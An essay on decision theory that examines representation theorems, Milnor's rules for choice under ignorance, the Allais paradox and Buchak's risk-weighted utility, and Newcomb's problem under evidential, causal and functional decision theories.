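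The commuter shows how the proof goes. As before, a rainy walk under the umbrella is as good to her as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome (dry, hands free) and otherwise the worst (soaked). By continuity, a dry walk carrying the umbrella has a matching gamble too. Say that it gives an 80% chance. Independence lets us swap each outcome for its matching gamble. If the chance of rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella is then as good as a 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77 chance of the best outcome, while leaving it gives a 0.70 chance. The axioms also imply that she prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so she must prefer to take the umbrella. (The proof treats a gamble over gambles as a single gamble with the overall probabilities.)

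Measuring her utilities with gambles required assuming that she maximises expected utility, but the axioms guarantee that she does.

Completeness and transitivity wouldn't be enough for this. As Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they yield only an order, and any numbers in the right order represent it equally well. Suppose one fifty-fifty gamble has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If we renumber the top prize from 5 to 10, the prizes stay in the same order, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and is now the higher of the two.

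The four axioms leave the content of the utilities open. Someone who likes nothing better than getting soaked can satisfy all of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with probabilities. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for choices where no probabilities are given, such as bets on the weather. His agent ranks acts, each of which has some outcome in every possible state of the world. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, her ranking of them depends only on their outcomes in the other states. If her ranking satisfies this and several more technical axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, using a single assignment of probabilities to the states and a utility function that is again unique apart from its zero and unit. For example, if she would rather win $10 on rain than $10 on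 dry weather, she counts as thinking rain more likely.

Savage's theorem derives a person's probabilities from her ranking of acts, which is the reverse of predicting first and choosing afterwards. His axioms don't determine which probabilities or utilities she has, so someone who is nearly certain of something absurd can still satisfy them.

### One table, four rules

Savage's agent always acts as if she had probabilities. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for an agent who knows what each act would yield in each state but has no idea how probable the states are. His best-known example appeared in the 1954 version of the study. Milnor gave only the numbers, but we can suppose that they are the utilities for a farmer who must choose a crop before he knows what the season will be like:

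| | Wet | Warm | Drought | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Melons | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Beans | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Four well-known rules recommend four different crops:

- Equal weighting, which goes back to Laplace, treats every season as equally likely. Wheat averages 1.25 and the other crops average 1, so the farmer plants wheat.
- The best-worst-case rule, or maximin, looks only at the lowest payoff. That is 1 for grass and 0 for everything else, so he plants grass.
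- Hurwicz's rule gives weight α to a crop's best payoff and 1 − α to its worst. The scores are 2α for wheat, 1 for grass, 4α for melons and 3α for beans, so he plants melons if α is above 1/4.
- The least-regret rule, which Savage proposed, looks at how far each crop falls short of the best crop for that season. The largest shortfall is 2 for wheat, 3 for grass, 2 for melons and 1 for beans, so he plants beans.

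The farmer's information about what each crop would yield is the same throughout, and so are his utilities. Only the rule changes.

A defender could attribute some of the rules' choices to different predictions, but not the choice of beans. Equal weighting gives each season a probability of 1/4. Grass would make sense for a farmer who was sure of a drought, and melons for one who was sure of warm weather. But if the farmer tossed a fair coin between wheat and melons, his average payoffs in the four seasons would be 1, 3, 0 and ½, which is at least as good as beans in every season and better in a frost. So no probabilities could make beans better than both wheat and melons, and a farmer who thinks beans are the single best choice can't be ranking the crops by expected utility, whatever his forecast.

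Milnor listed ten conditions that one might want a rule to meet. All four rules give a complete and transitive ranking (ordering), ignore how we label the states (symmetry), and prefer an act that is better in every state (domination). They also don't change their ranking abruptly when payoffs change slightly (continuity), or at all when we rescale every payoff in the same way (linearity). Four other conditions separate them:

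| Condition | Equal weighting | Best worst case | Hurwicz | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: adding an act doesn't change how the old acts rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity: a bonus paid in one state, whatever the agent does, changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Column duplication: splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
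| Convexity: a coin toss between two equally good acts is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Small changes to the farm show each failure. Suppose rice becomes available and is worth 4 in a wet season and 0 otherwise. The largest regret for beans rises to 3, while for wheat it stays at 2, so the least-regret rule switches from beans to wheat. The rule does not choose rice, whose largest regret is 4.

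Suppose instead that the government pays every farmer a grant worth 2 in a drought and 1 in a frost, whatever he planted. Wheat's worst case becomes 2 and grass's stays at 1, so the best-worst-case rule switches from grass to wheat. Hurwicz's rule switches from melons to wheat if α is, say, 0.3.

The result of equal weighting depends on how finely we divide the seasons. If we split warm seasons by whether the village football team wins its league, there are five states, and melons average 1.6 to wheat's 1.4. Finally, rice and melons each score 4α under Hurwicz's rule. A coin toss between them is worth 2 in a wet or warm season, so it scores only 2α.

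Milnor showed that none of the four rules meets the whole list, a demonstration Suppes (1955) called elegant in *Decision Processes*, his review of the book that included Milnor's paper. Milnor also proved that each rule is the only one to meet a particular subset of the list. All four subsets include ordering, symmetry and domination. The subset for equal weighting adds only row adjunction and column linearity. The subset for the best-worst-case rule adds continuity, row adjunction, column duplication and convexity. The subset for Hurwicz's rule adds continuity, linearity, row adjunction and column duplication. The subset for least regret adds continuity, column linearity, column duplication, convexity and a weaker form of row adjunction, which covers only new acts that in no state beat all the old ones.

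So if the farmer accepts the conditions for equal weighting, he should plant wheat, and if he accepts those for least regret, he should plant beans. In both cases, the axioms settle the act. Milnor's conditions for Hurwicz's rule don't, because they leave α undetermined. A farmer who accepts them all plants grass if α is below 1/4 and melons if it is above, and he has to get α from somewhere else. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who proposed the rule, had already derived it from axioms before Milnor's paper.

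A shorter list of axioms than Milnor's leads to the same problem. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) proves that no rule can satisfy transitivity, row adjunction, column duplication, symmetry between two equally unknown states, and a stronger form of domination. This form requires us to prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

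His proof needs only payoffs of 1 and 2. By symmetry, an act that pays (2, 1) is as good as one that pays (1, 2). If we split the second state in two, (2, 1, 1) must still be as good as (1, 2, 2). A third act, (2, 2, 1), is also as good as (1, 2, 2) by symmetry, since they differ only in a swap of the first and last states. So by transitivity, (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1). But (2, 2, 1) pays more in the middle state and the same in the other two.

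Gustafsson uses this to defend equal weighting. The usual complaint is that its verdicts depend on how we divide up the states, and he replies that every plausible rule has this problem. That seems right if we accept the stronger form of domination, which the other three rules all violate. Those rules also have other problems. A central objection to the best-worst-case rule, described by Puppe and Schlag (2006) in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs however low they are. Marchant, in *Decision under complete uncertainty*, compares an act that pays either 1 or 1,000,000 with an act that pays 0 or one of a thousand amounts from 900,000 to 900,999. Any rule based only on the best and worst outcomes picks the first act.

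### Consistency or advice

The theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage take an agent's ranking of options as given. They show that if the ranking satisfies the axioms, the agent behaves *as if* she were maximising expected utility, whether or not she calculates anything.

This may be enough for economists who want to predict behaviour. In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2009) separate a model's predictions from its "story". The story here is that people form probabilities and choose the act with the highest expected utility. They think a story needn't be literally true for the model to be useful, although a plausible one is a reason to trust the predictions in new cases. But the argument from axioms was that people choose their acts by deduction, and a model that would predict those acts equally well without any deduction is little evidence for that.

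The philosopher Martin Peterson complains that the standard approach is also no help to someone who is trying to decide. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, a LessWrong post, quotes his example of a forty-year-old woman who wonders whether to divorce her husband. The standard approach would have her work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, but whether she prefers to divorce is what she wanted help with. She would then check that her preferences are consistent, and if they are, she may do whatever she likes, regardless of what she believes and desires.

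Peterson would have her first assign probabilities and utilities to the outcomes. He offers four axioms that are supposed to imply that an act's utility equals its expected utility, so that she can work out her preference about the divorce from those numbers.

Several commenters on the post were unimpressed. One pointed out that somebody has to elicit the woman's beliefs and values, and Peterson's axioms don't make that easier. The commenter also mentioned an attempt to compute an optimal diet that prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar a day. If the utilities were consistent, neither expected utility theory nor Peterson's version would rule that out. The commenter also suspected that Peterson's argument was circular. One of his axioms lets us adjust the utilities of equally probable outcomes as long as the act's total utility stays the same, but he is trying to prove how to get an act's utility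 from several outcomes in the first place.

Another commenter attacked his proposal for measuring utilities, which uses a person's uncertainty about what she would choose. If she thinks she is twice as likely to pick salmon as tuna, salmon has twice the utility. Suppose she thinks there is a 3/4 chance that she would take a certain photo over $20, and an even chance that she would take it over $30. Then $30 has three times the utility of $20, so there should be a 1/4 chance that she would take $20 over $30. But she is certain that she would take the $30. (Someone else suggested that the odds might apply only before she has worked out her utilities.)

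These objections weaken Peterson's alternative more than his complaint, but the complaint seems only half right. The commuter just had to compare some simple gambles, and the axioms guided her by extending those comparisons to the harder choice of whether to take the umbrella. She didn't need to know in advance which she preferred.

A deduction establishes its conclusion only for someone who would rather accept the conclusion than reject a premise. Suppose the commuter is sure about her 70% and 80% comparisons and equally sure that she would rather leave the umbrella at home. The axioms imply that she can't keep all of these preferences, but they don't determine whether she should revise a comparison, change her mind about the umbrella or give up the independence axiom.

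### The Allais choices

Many people do reject a premise. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that make independence look much less obvious. In each, somebody draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

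People often choose A over B because A guarantees a million. They also often choose D over C, because 10% and 11% seem like nearly the same chance and 5 million is much more than 1 million. But A and B give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1–11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. By Savage's sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

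No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, preferring A to B requires 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5), and preferring D to C requires the reverse inequality.

Dekel and Lipman credit Allais and Daniel Ellsberg with the insights that led economists to completely reconsider expected utility. Peter Fishburn, who reviewed theories in Savage's tradition up to 1980, noted abundant evidence that people often violate the theories' assumptions, even after careful thought. A defender of the theories can dismiss these violations as mistakes. Philosophers who think the Allais choices are rational pose a more serious challenge.

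Lara Buchak defends them with a theory that she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). An agent has probabilities, utilities and a third attitude, a risk function r, which determines how much a chance of doing better counts. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If we order an option's outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(xᵢ or better)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 to n.

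The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose r(p) = p², and the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2. A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent takes A. C scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and D scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes D. With the same utilities, someone who maximises expected utility takes B in the first choice, because its expected utility is 0.89 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 and A's is 1.

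Some of the farmer's rules are extreme cases of this formula. If r is 0 for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts. If r equals α for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, the result is Hurwicz's rule.

Buchak's theory has its own representation theorem, which replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom. So deducing a rule from axioms favours expected utility only if one has already chosen the axioms that lead to it. Her axioms also don't fix the risk function r, just as the standard axioms don't fix the utilities.

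Defenders of independence can reply that the table describes the prizes badly. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing when one was likely to get nothing anyway. If the 0 in option B is a worse outcome than the 0 in option D, the choices break no axiom. Steele and Stefánsson report that the philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way. If a car seems better or worse depending on which car it is compared with, either its description should include that difference or the difference shouldn't affect its ranking.

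But if we could redescribe outcomes without limit, the axioms would rule out nothing. Broome therefore proposes a principle, quoted by Gustafsson, that counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restriction seems sensible, but it means we have to decide whether disappointment is a good reason for a preference before we can tell whether somebody has broken the axioms.

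Another reply is that Buchak's agent can't stick to her plans. Suppose she chooses A over B, but before collecting the prize she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven and can choose again, between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. With the risk function above, these score 1 and (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so she switches to the gamble she turned down earlier. Someone who maximises expected utility would never reverse her choice just because she learned something she had already planned for. This does look like a drawback, but whether it makes Buchak's agent irrational depends on how far she is bound by her earlier plan.

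### What could select the axioms

The reply about plans supports an axiom by pointing to trouble for people who violate it. The best-known argument of this type is the money pump, an argument for transitivity. Suppose you find B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but you strictly prefer A to C. If you start with A, you should be willing to swap it for B, then swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. You would end up with A again and less money.

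A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a LessWrong post, described somebody who doesn't mind this. He buys a used sedan for $10,000 on Monday. On Tuesday he trades it and $5 for a Harley Davidson, on Wednesday he trades that and $5 for a sports car, and on Thursday he sells the sports car back for $9,995. He is $15 poorer, but he got to drive three vehicles. The example shows that we have to know which outcomes matter to him before we can call the trades a loss. It doesn't refute transitivity, because driving the vehicles is an outcome he could value like any other.

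Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, argue more generally in *Winning isn't enough* against adopting whichever norms of rationality "win", or perform best. They consider four things that winning could mean.

The most familiar is avoiding sequences of acts that one is certain are worse than some alternative, such as the trades in a money pump. Clifton and his co-author reply that arguments of this kind show only that an agent who avoids such sequences behaves as if she had some probabilities and utilities, not which ones she should have or how she should decide. An agent could use a range of probabilities and a rule that permits several plans, choose among those plans on other grounds, and still never suffer a sure loss. Clifton and his co-author also mention a view on which a person isn't obliged to protect herself at other times from losses. On that view, Buchak's agent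 does nothing wrong when she abandons her plan.

Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. But proofs that a method does so usually assume that the agent can observe how well it did and has unlimited chances to try again. Neither is true of the decisions they care about, which are those that matter most for the distant future.

If winning means having done well so far, we need a reason to expect the next problem to resemble the earlier ones. Gut feeling, for example, may be good at judging people and bad at picking stocks. We can explain the difference with beliefs about how the two tasks work, but those beliefs need a justification too, and justifying them by past success leads to a regress.

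The last possibility is to choose a rule because it recommends acts that already seem right. Clifton and his co-author object that if we should judge acts by their consequences, we can't test a rule by whether it recommends a particular act. If they are right, the appeal of the guaranteed million in Allais's example isn't enough to refute independence. One would also have to find something wrong with independence as a principle.

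Their main claim seems right for Milnor's farmer. Wheat does best in a wet season, melons in a warm one and grass in a drought. To say which crop is best overall, we have to weigh the seasons against each other, and the rules do this differently. They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor or the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle of indifference would lead the farmer to plant wheat, but only because it supplies the probabilities he lacked.

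*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a fact about which decision theory is best. It compares the question to arguing about the best programming language. The post grants that a better theory is one that leads to better outcomes, but argues that this could mean that people who act as the theory recommends do better, that people who *adopt* it do better, or that programmers who build machines to follow it get better results. These would differ if, for example, a demon punished people for adopting a theory but not for acting in line with it. Once we specify which we mean, the post argues, there is nothing left to debate.

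One reply in the comments compares decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had several useful ways of classifying materials, and if they had concluded that none was best, they would have missed a much better theory. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but it doesn't identify a standard that could settle the farmer's case, where everybody already agrees about what each crop would yield in each season.

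Even if anti-realism is true and no fact makes one set of axioms correct, the farmer still has to plant something. Clifton and his co-author, who don't assume that there is such a fact, think we can still reflect on which principles we find most compelling, as people do in ethics.

### Adopting axioms

Suppose that adopting axioms is itself a decision. According to the argument from axioms, it should then follow from axioms the farmer already has. If it does, he chose earlier, when he adopted those axioms, and we can ask whether that decision followed from still earlier axioms. If it doesn't, he has made at least one decision that wasn't a deduction.

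The farmer might try to use the rules to choose between the rules. Suppose he needs a rule only for this season. Adopting equal weighting leads to wheat, adopting the best-worst-case rule leads to grass, and so on. Adopting a rule therefore has the same payoffs as planting the crop it recommends, so the table of rules has the same numbers as the table of crops. Each rule then recommends itself (provided that α is above 1/4), so the farmer still has the problem he started with.

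A rule applied to a lifetime of decisions could recommend replacing itself, perhaps because another rule is quicker to use. But whether the farmer should switch would still depend on the rule he was using at the time.

A better reply for the defender is that nobody *decides* to adopt axioms. The commuter can't make herself find the independence axiom convincing because it would be useful, just as she can't decide to believe that it is sunny. She thinks about examples, and the axiom either seems right to her or doesn't. This avoids the regress. She might still need something more to get from her axioms to an act, but that is a separate problem.

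But then the defender has to give up the claim that choosing happens when the axioms are fixed, and say instead that it consists of accepting some principles and deducing an act from them. This view is reasonable and fits the theorems well, but it puts much of what the thesis was supposed to explain into the words "under fixed axioms". A farmer who rejects the best-worst-case rule because a drought grant shouldn't affect what he plants has formed an opinion about how to choose, without predicting the weather or finding out how much he values melons.

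## What to suppose when predicting the result of an option

The commuter could work out her expected utilities without settling what it means to *suppose* that she takes an umbrella, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Some problems do require settling this, because "What will happen if I do A?" has at least three readings, and they can favour different options even when the agent's information, utilities and selection rule stay the same. A defender of the reduction thesis therefore has to show that choosing a reading is also a matter of prediction.

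Each reading gives its own probability for an outcome o:

- The conditional probability, P(o | A), is the probability that o and A both happen divided by the probability of A. It takes account of everything that doing A would be evidence for.
- The probability under an intervention, P(o | do(A)), is the probability of o if something sets the act to A from outside its usual causes. Whatever the act doesn't affect keeps the probability it had.
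- The third is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent's decision algorithm outputs A. The algorithm is the abstract computation that takes her situation as input and returns an act. If anything else runs that computation, or models it accurately, its output changes along with hers.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening with a substance whose users get a certain disease less often, perhaps only because health-conscious people both take it and exercise. Say that half the population exercises. Of the people who exercise, 80% take the substance and 10% get the disease. Of the rest, 20% take it and 30% get the disease. Then 14% of users fall ill, against 26% of non-users. But if researchers hand out the substance at random, half of each group exercises and 20% of each group falls ill.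 With c for whether someone exercises, the two calculations are:

P(o | A) = Σ_c P(o | A, c) · P(c | A)

P(o | do(A)) = Σ_c P(o | A, c) · P(c)

Seeing that someone takes the substance tells us that she probably exercises, whereas giving it to her tells us nothing about that.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced a problem in which conditioning and intervening favour different choices. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box or both. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose he is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, and that she knows this and cares only about money.

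| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in the twins' prisoner's dilemma, but the predictor is sometimes wrong, so world counting can't rule out any cells.

If she uses conditional probabilities, her choice is evidence about what the predictor did:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
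- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory uses these probabilities, so it recommends taking one box. Its best-known version comes from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes Newcomb problems as cases where you see your acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could.

Causal decision theory uses the probability under an intervention, or something close to it. The predictor has already gone, and nothing she does now affects the opaque box. If p is the probability that it is full, then p is the same for both options:

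- One box: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The calculation is the same as for the twins, so under evidential decision theory she should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

Some philosophers have argued that evidential and causal decision theory agree once the agent considers all her evidence. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, mentions Ellery Eells and Huw Price as prominent examples. Suppose the predictor bases his predictions on people's inclinations, which he detects perfectly, and that 1% of people act against their inclination. An agent can then infer that the opaque box is full if she feels inclined to take one box, and empty if she feels inclined to take both. In either case, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Once she knows her inclination, her act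 gives her no further evidence about the box, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both. But Stern points out that the predictor might also predict whether people will follow through on their inclinations, in which case her act is still evidence about the box.

### A dispute about causes

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, offer a more general way to reconcile causal and evidential decision theory. They argue that both theories can maximise expected utility using conditional probabilities, but that evidential decision theorists condition on the act itself, while causal decision theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes them as claiming that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". On their account, the two sides differ because causal decision theorists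 think that an intervention occurs when somebody decides, and evidential decision theorists deny it.

This would suit a defender of the reduction thesis well. Whether an intervention occurs is a question about causes, so the agent could work out what to suppose by forming accurate beliefs about the world.

The argument uses causal graphs, which have an arrow from each cause to its effects. An axiom called the Causal Markov Condition implies that two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have conditioned on something they both cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both her act and the prediction, so the two are correlated. The argument then adds an intervention, a further cause that can set her act to either option and has no causes in the graph. The intervention has no effect on the prediction and shares no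 cause with it, so by the axiom they are independent. The probability that the opaque box is full, given an intervention to take one box, is therefore p. Conditional expected utility now favours taking both boxes.

But the agent has good reason to think that she *isn't* intervening. An intervention would be a choice that the predictor couldn't foresee, and he has foreseen 99% of the choices made by people in her position. If whether she is intervening were simply a question of fact, she should probably conclude that she isn't and take one box.

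Stern describes a reply on behalf of people who take both boxes. They can hold that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the problem, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then choose as if she were intervening, however likely it is that she isn't. This preserves the recommendation to take both boxes but weakens the case for the reduction thesis. The agent would be setting aside something she firmly believes about her own situation because of a view about which choices the norms cover, not because of a prediction.

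Schwarz doubts that the interventions are always available. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines her act, and the predictor makes mistakes only because his evidence about her disposition is imperfect. Then no outside cause can set her act, but she still seems to face a choice. Robots face choices too, and almost nobody thinks they are free from prior causes. Or suppose random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her reach for one box or both. These fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention, but she can't control them. It would be odd to evaluate a decision by how things go for people with muscle spasms.

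Even when an agent is sure that she is intervening, the argument has two gaps, both of which Stern discusses. The first arises when she has evidence about the effects of her acts. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. To simplify, suppose also that smoking always makes a baby underweight, as does a more dangerous genetic condition, that nothing else does, and that one baby in ten has the condition. Then her baby must have the condition if she doesn't smoke, but the probability is only 10% if she does. Smoking has no effect on the baby's genes, but conditioning on an intervention to smoke makes smoking look like a way to protect the baby. The Markov condition doesn't prevent this because she has also conditioned on the baby's low weight, which is a common effect of smoking and the genetic condition.

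The other gap is that the agent may be unsure about the chances. In an example that Schwarz works through, there is a good outcome that act A does nothing to bring about, and the agent finds two hypotheses equally likely. According to one, the chance that she intervenes to do A and the chance of the good outcome are both 0.9. According to the other, both are 0.1. The outcome is independent of the intervention on each hypothesis. But if she intervenes to do A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, so the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to

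0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Glymour and Meek's rule would then have her do A for the sake of an outcome that she knows A doesn't promote.

Stern has suggested two repairs. In an earlier paper, he evaluated each act separately under every causal hypothesis K, and then averaged the results using the agent's credence in each hypothesis, Cr(K):

EU(A) = Σ_K Cr(K) Σ_o Cr(o | do(A), K) · u(o)

This works for the example above, because A can no longer count as evidence for a hypothesis. Schwarz replies that it also makes interventions unnecessary. If the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each, whether we condition on the act or on an intervention. But in another post, Schwarz notes that if the agent knows the predictor's success rate, an orthodox causal model arguably treats Newcomb's problem as a single hypothesis,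 on which her act and the prediction are correlated. If she then conditions on her act, she takes one box. So the recommendation depends on how we divide up the hypotheses, and we couldn't settle that by learning more about the boxes.

The newer repair, in *The Chances of Choices*, restricts what counts as a choice. Stern suggests that when someone genuinely chooses, the chances immediately beforehand don't favour any of her options. In Schwarz's example, the chance of intervening to do A would then be 0.5 on both hypotheses, so doing A would be no evidence for either. Stern argues that this condition closes both gaps, but he leaves open whether we should accept it. It sounds demanding, since people usually come to a decision with habits and a personality that make some options more likely. If we accept it, the two camps could share a decision rule. Their disagreement would then be about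 what genuine agency is, which doesn't seem to be a question about what will happen to the money.

### Agreeing about the boxes

The founders of causal decision theory saw the disagreement differently. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that when somebody weighs a major decision, it is rational to ask what would happen if they performed each act. In the notation of Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, their rule is to maximise

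U(A) = Σ_o P(A □→ o) · V(o)

where A □→ o means "if I were to do A, o would happen" and V(o) is the value of o. The probability attaches to the whole conditional sentence, which isn't the same as the probability of o given A. In Newcomb's problem, "if I were to take one box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the box is already full, so its probability is p.

This rule works only if there is a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Gallow gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that wins $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the rule scores this terrible bet at zero, the same as turning it down.

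David Lewis avoided the problem with what he called dependency hypotheses, which specify the chances of the outcomes for each act the agent might choose. The agent evaluates each act under each hypothesis and weights the results by her present credence in the hypothesis. James Joyce went further and allowed the chances to be indeterminate. He also described decision making as "an essentially subjunctive endeavor", in which evaluating an act means asking what would happen if one performed it. Gallow argues that these theories are all versions of one counterfactual theory and that they agree in many circumstances. All of them recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

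Someone who takes one box can accept every premise these philosophers use. She can agree that the opaque box is already full or empty, that her choice has no effect on it, and that she would get $1,000 more by taking both. A causal decision theorist can agree that people who take one box nearly always leave richer, and that learning she was about to take one box would be excellent news. They still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about whether to choose the act that would improve the chooser's situation or the act that would be the best news.

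One-boxers' greater winnings don't settle the question either. Gibbard and Harper reply that if a good predictor rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will do well. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, asks whether both sides accept this or whether it is just more doctrine that one-boxers may consistently deny. I think they can deny it, or at least deny that the people rewarded are irrational.

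Both sides have to accept that one-boxers usually leave with more money, but they disagree about whether this shows that one-boxers chose well.

A defender of the reduction thesis could reply that some facts are still in dispute, namely which counterfactuals are true. But people use counterfactuals in more than one way. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper on Gibbard and Harper's conditionals, gives the example of someone obsessive about sleep who remarks that if he had got up at 6am rather than 8am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm rather than midnight. He is reasoning backwards from a later event to an earlier one, and what he says can easily be true. In the same way, "if I were to take both boxes, the opaque one would be empty" has a reading on which it is probably true. *Two-boxing is irrational* allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that they don't mean it that way. According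 to Gallow, the philosopher Brian Skyrms similarly stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed everything outside the agent's causal influence. A stipulation makes clear what the sentence means, but it can't show that we should base decisions on the sentence in that sense.

### Options nobody takes

An agent takes only one of her options, so she never observes how the others would have turned out. A commuter who carried an umbrella through a downpour is confident that she would have got soaked without it. The rain she saw is evidence for this only because she assumes that it would have fallen anyway.

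In Newcomb's problem, the dispute is over the corresponding assumption. Suppose an agent takes one box and finds $1,000,000. The other box still holds $1,000, so a causal decision theorist concludes that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Someone who reasons back from her choice to the prediction concludes that she would have had only $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen that she would take both. Both conclusions are consistent with what is actually in the boxes.

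Records of other people help with only some of the readings. If 990 of the last 1,000 people who took one box got rich, that supports the conditional prediction. To test the prediction about interventions, we could toss a coin to decide what each person takes. If the predictor can't foresee the coin, the opaque box will be full about equally often in both groups, and people who take both boxes will average about $1,000 more. But an evidential decision theorist can reasonably ask why someone who is deliberating should reason as if a coin were choosing for her.

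In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy, Abram Demski argues that agents who play repeatedly would often learn to make the same choice under either theory. If the predictor knows no better than the agent what she will do, an evidential agent will learn to take both boxes, because her own knowledge of her act makes the prediction uninformative. If the predictor knows better than she does, she will learn to take one. Demski thinks a causal agent would do the same, since no experiment would show her that her choice has no effect on the box. He concedes that this relies on contentious assumptions about how causal agents learn from experience.

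Repetition doesn't help an agent predict the result of an option she always avoids. If she is convinced that a door opens onto a pit, she will never open it, so she will never find out if she is wrong. If she is *certain* that she won't open it, the usual ratio doesn't define the conditional probability of falling given that she opens it, because the denominator, the probability that she opens it, is zero.

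An agent takes only one option, so predictions about the others have no actual outcome to match. These predictions aren't arbitrary. We have excellent reasons from physics, for example, to think that an unopened box keeps its contents. But they rely on assumptions about what would have stayed the same, and those assumptions vary with the kind of supposition the agent uses.

### Supposing a different output

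Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, has the agent suppose different outputs of her decision algorithm. As Schwarz describes it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, she asks what would happen if functional decision theory recommended taking one box in her situation, rather than what would happen if she took one box. If the predictor works by modelling her reasoning, his prediction changes along with the recommendation. The values are then $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as in evidential decision theory.

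The theories give different recommendations when we change the details. Suppose the predictor instead reads a gene that happens to correlate with people's choices. The gene doesn't depend on what her algorithm outputs, so functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The theories also disagree if the predictor models her reasoning but both boxes are transparent, so she can see the $1,000,000.

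| | Conditional probability | Intervention | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| He models her reasoning, opaque box | One box | Both | One box |
| He reads a gene, opaque box | One box | Both | Both |
| He models her reasoning, and she sees the money | Both | Both | One box |

The bottom row looks strange because she can see that taking both boxes would give her $1,001,000. The reasoning is that the predictor decided whether to fill the box based on what she would do on seeing it full, so people who would take both seldom see a full box.

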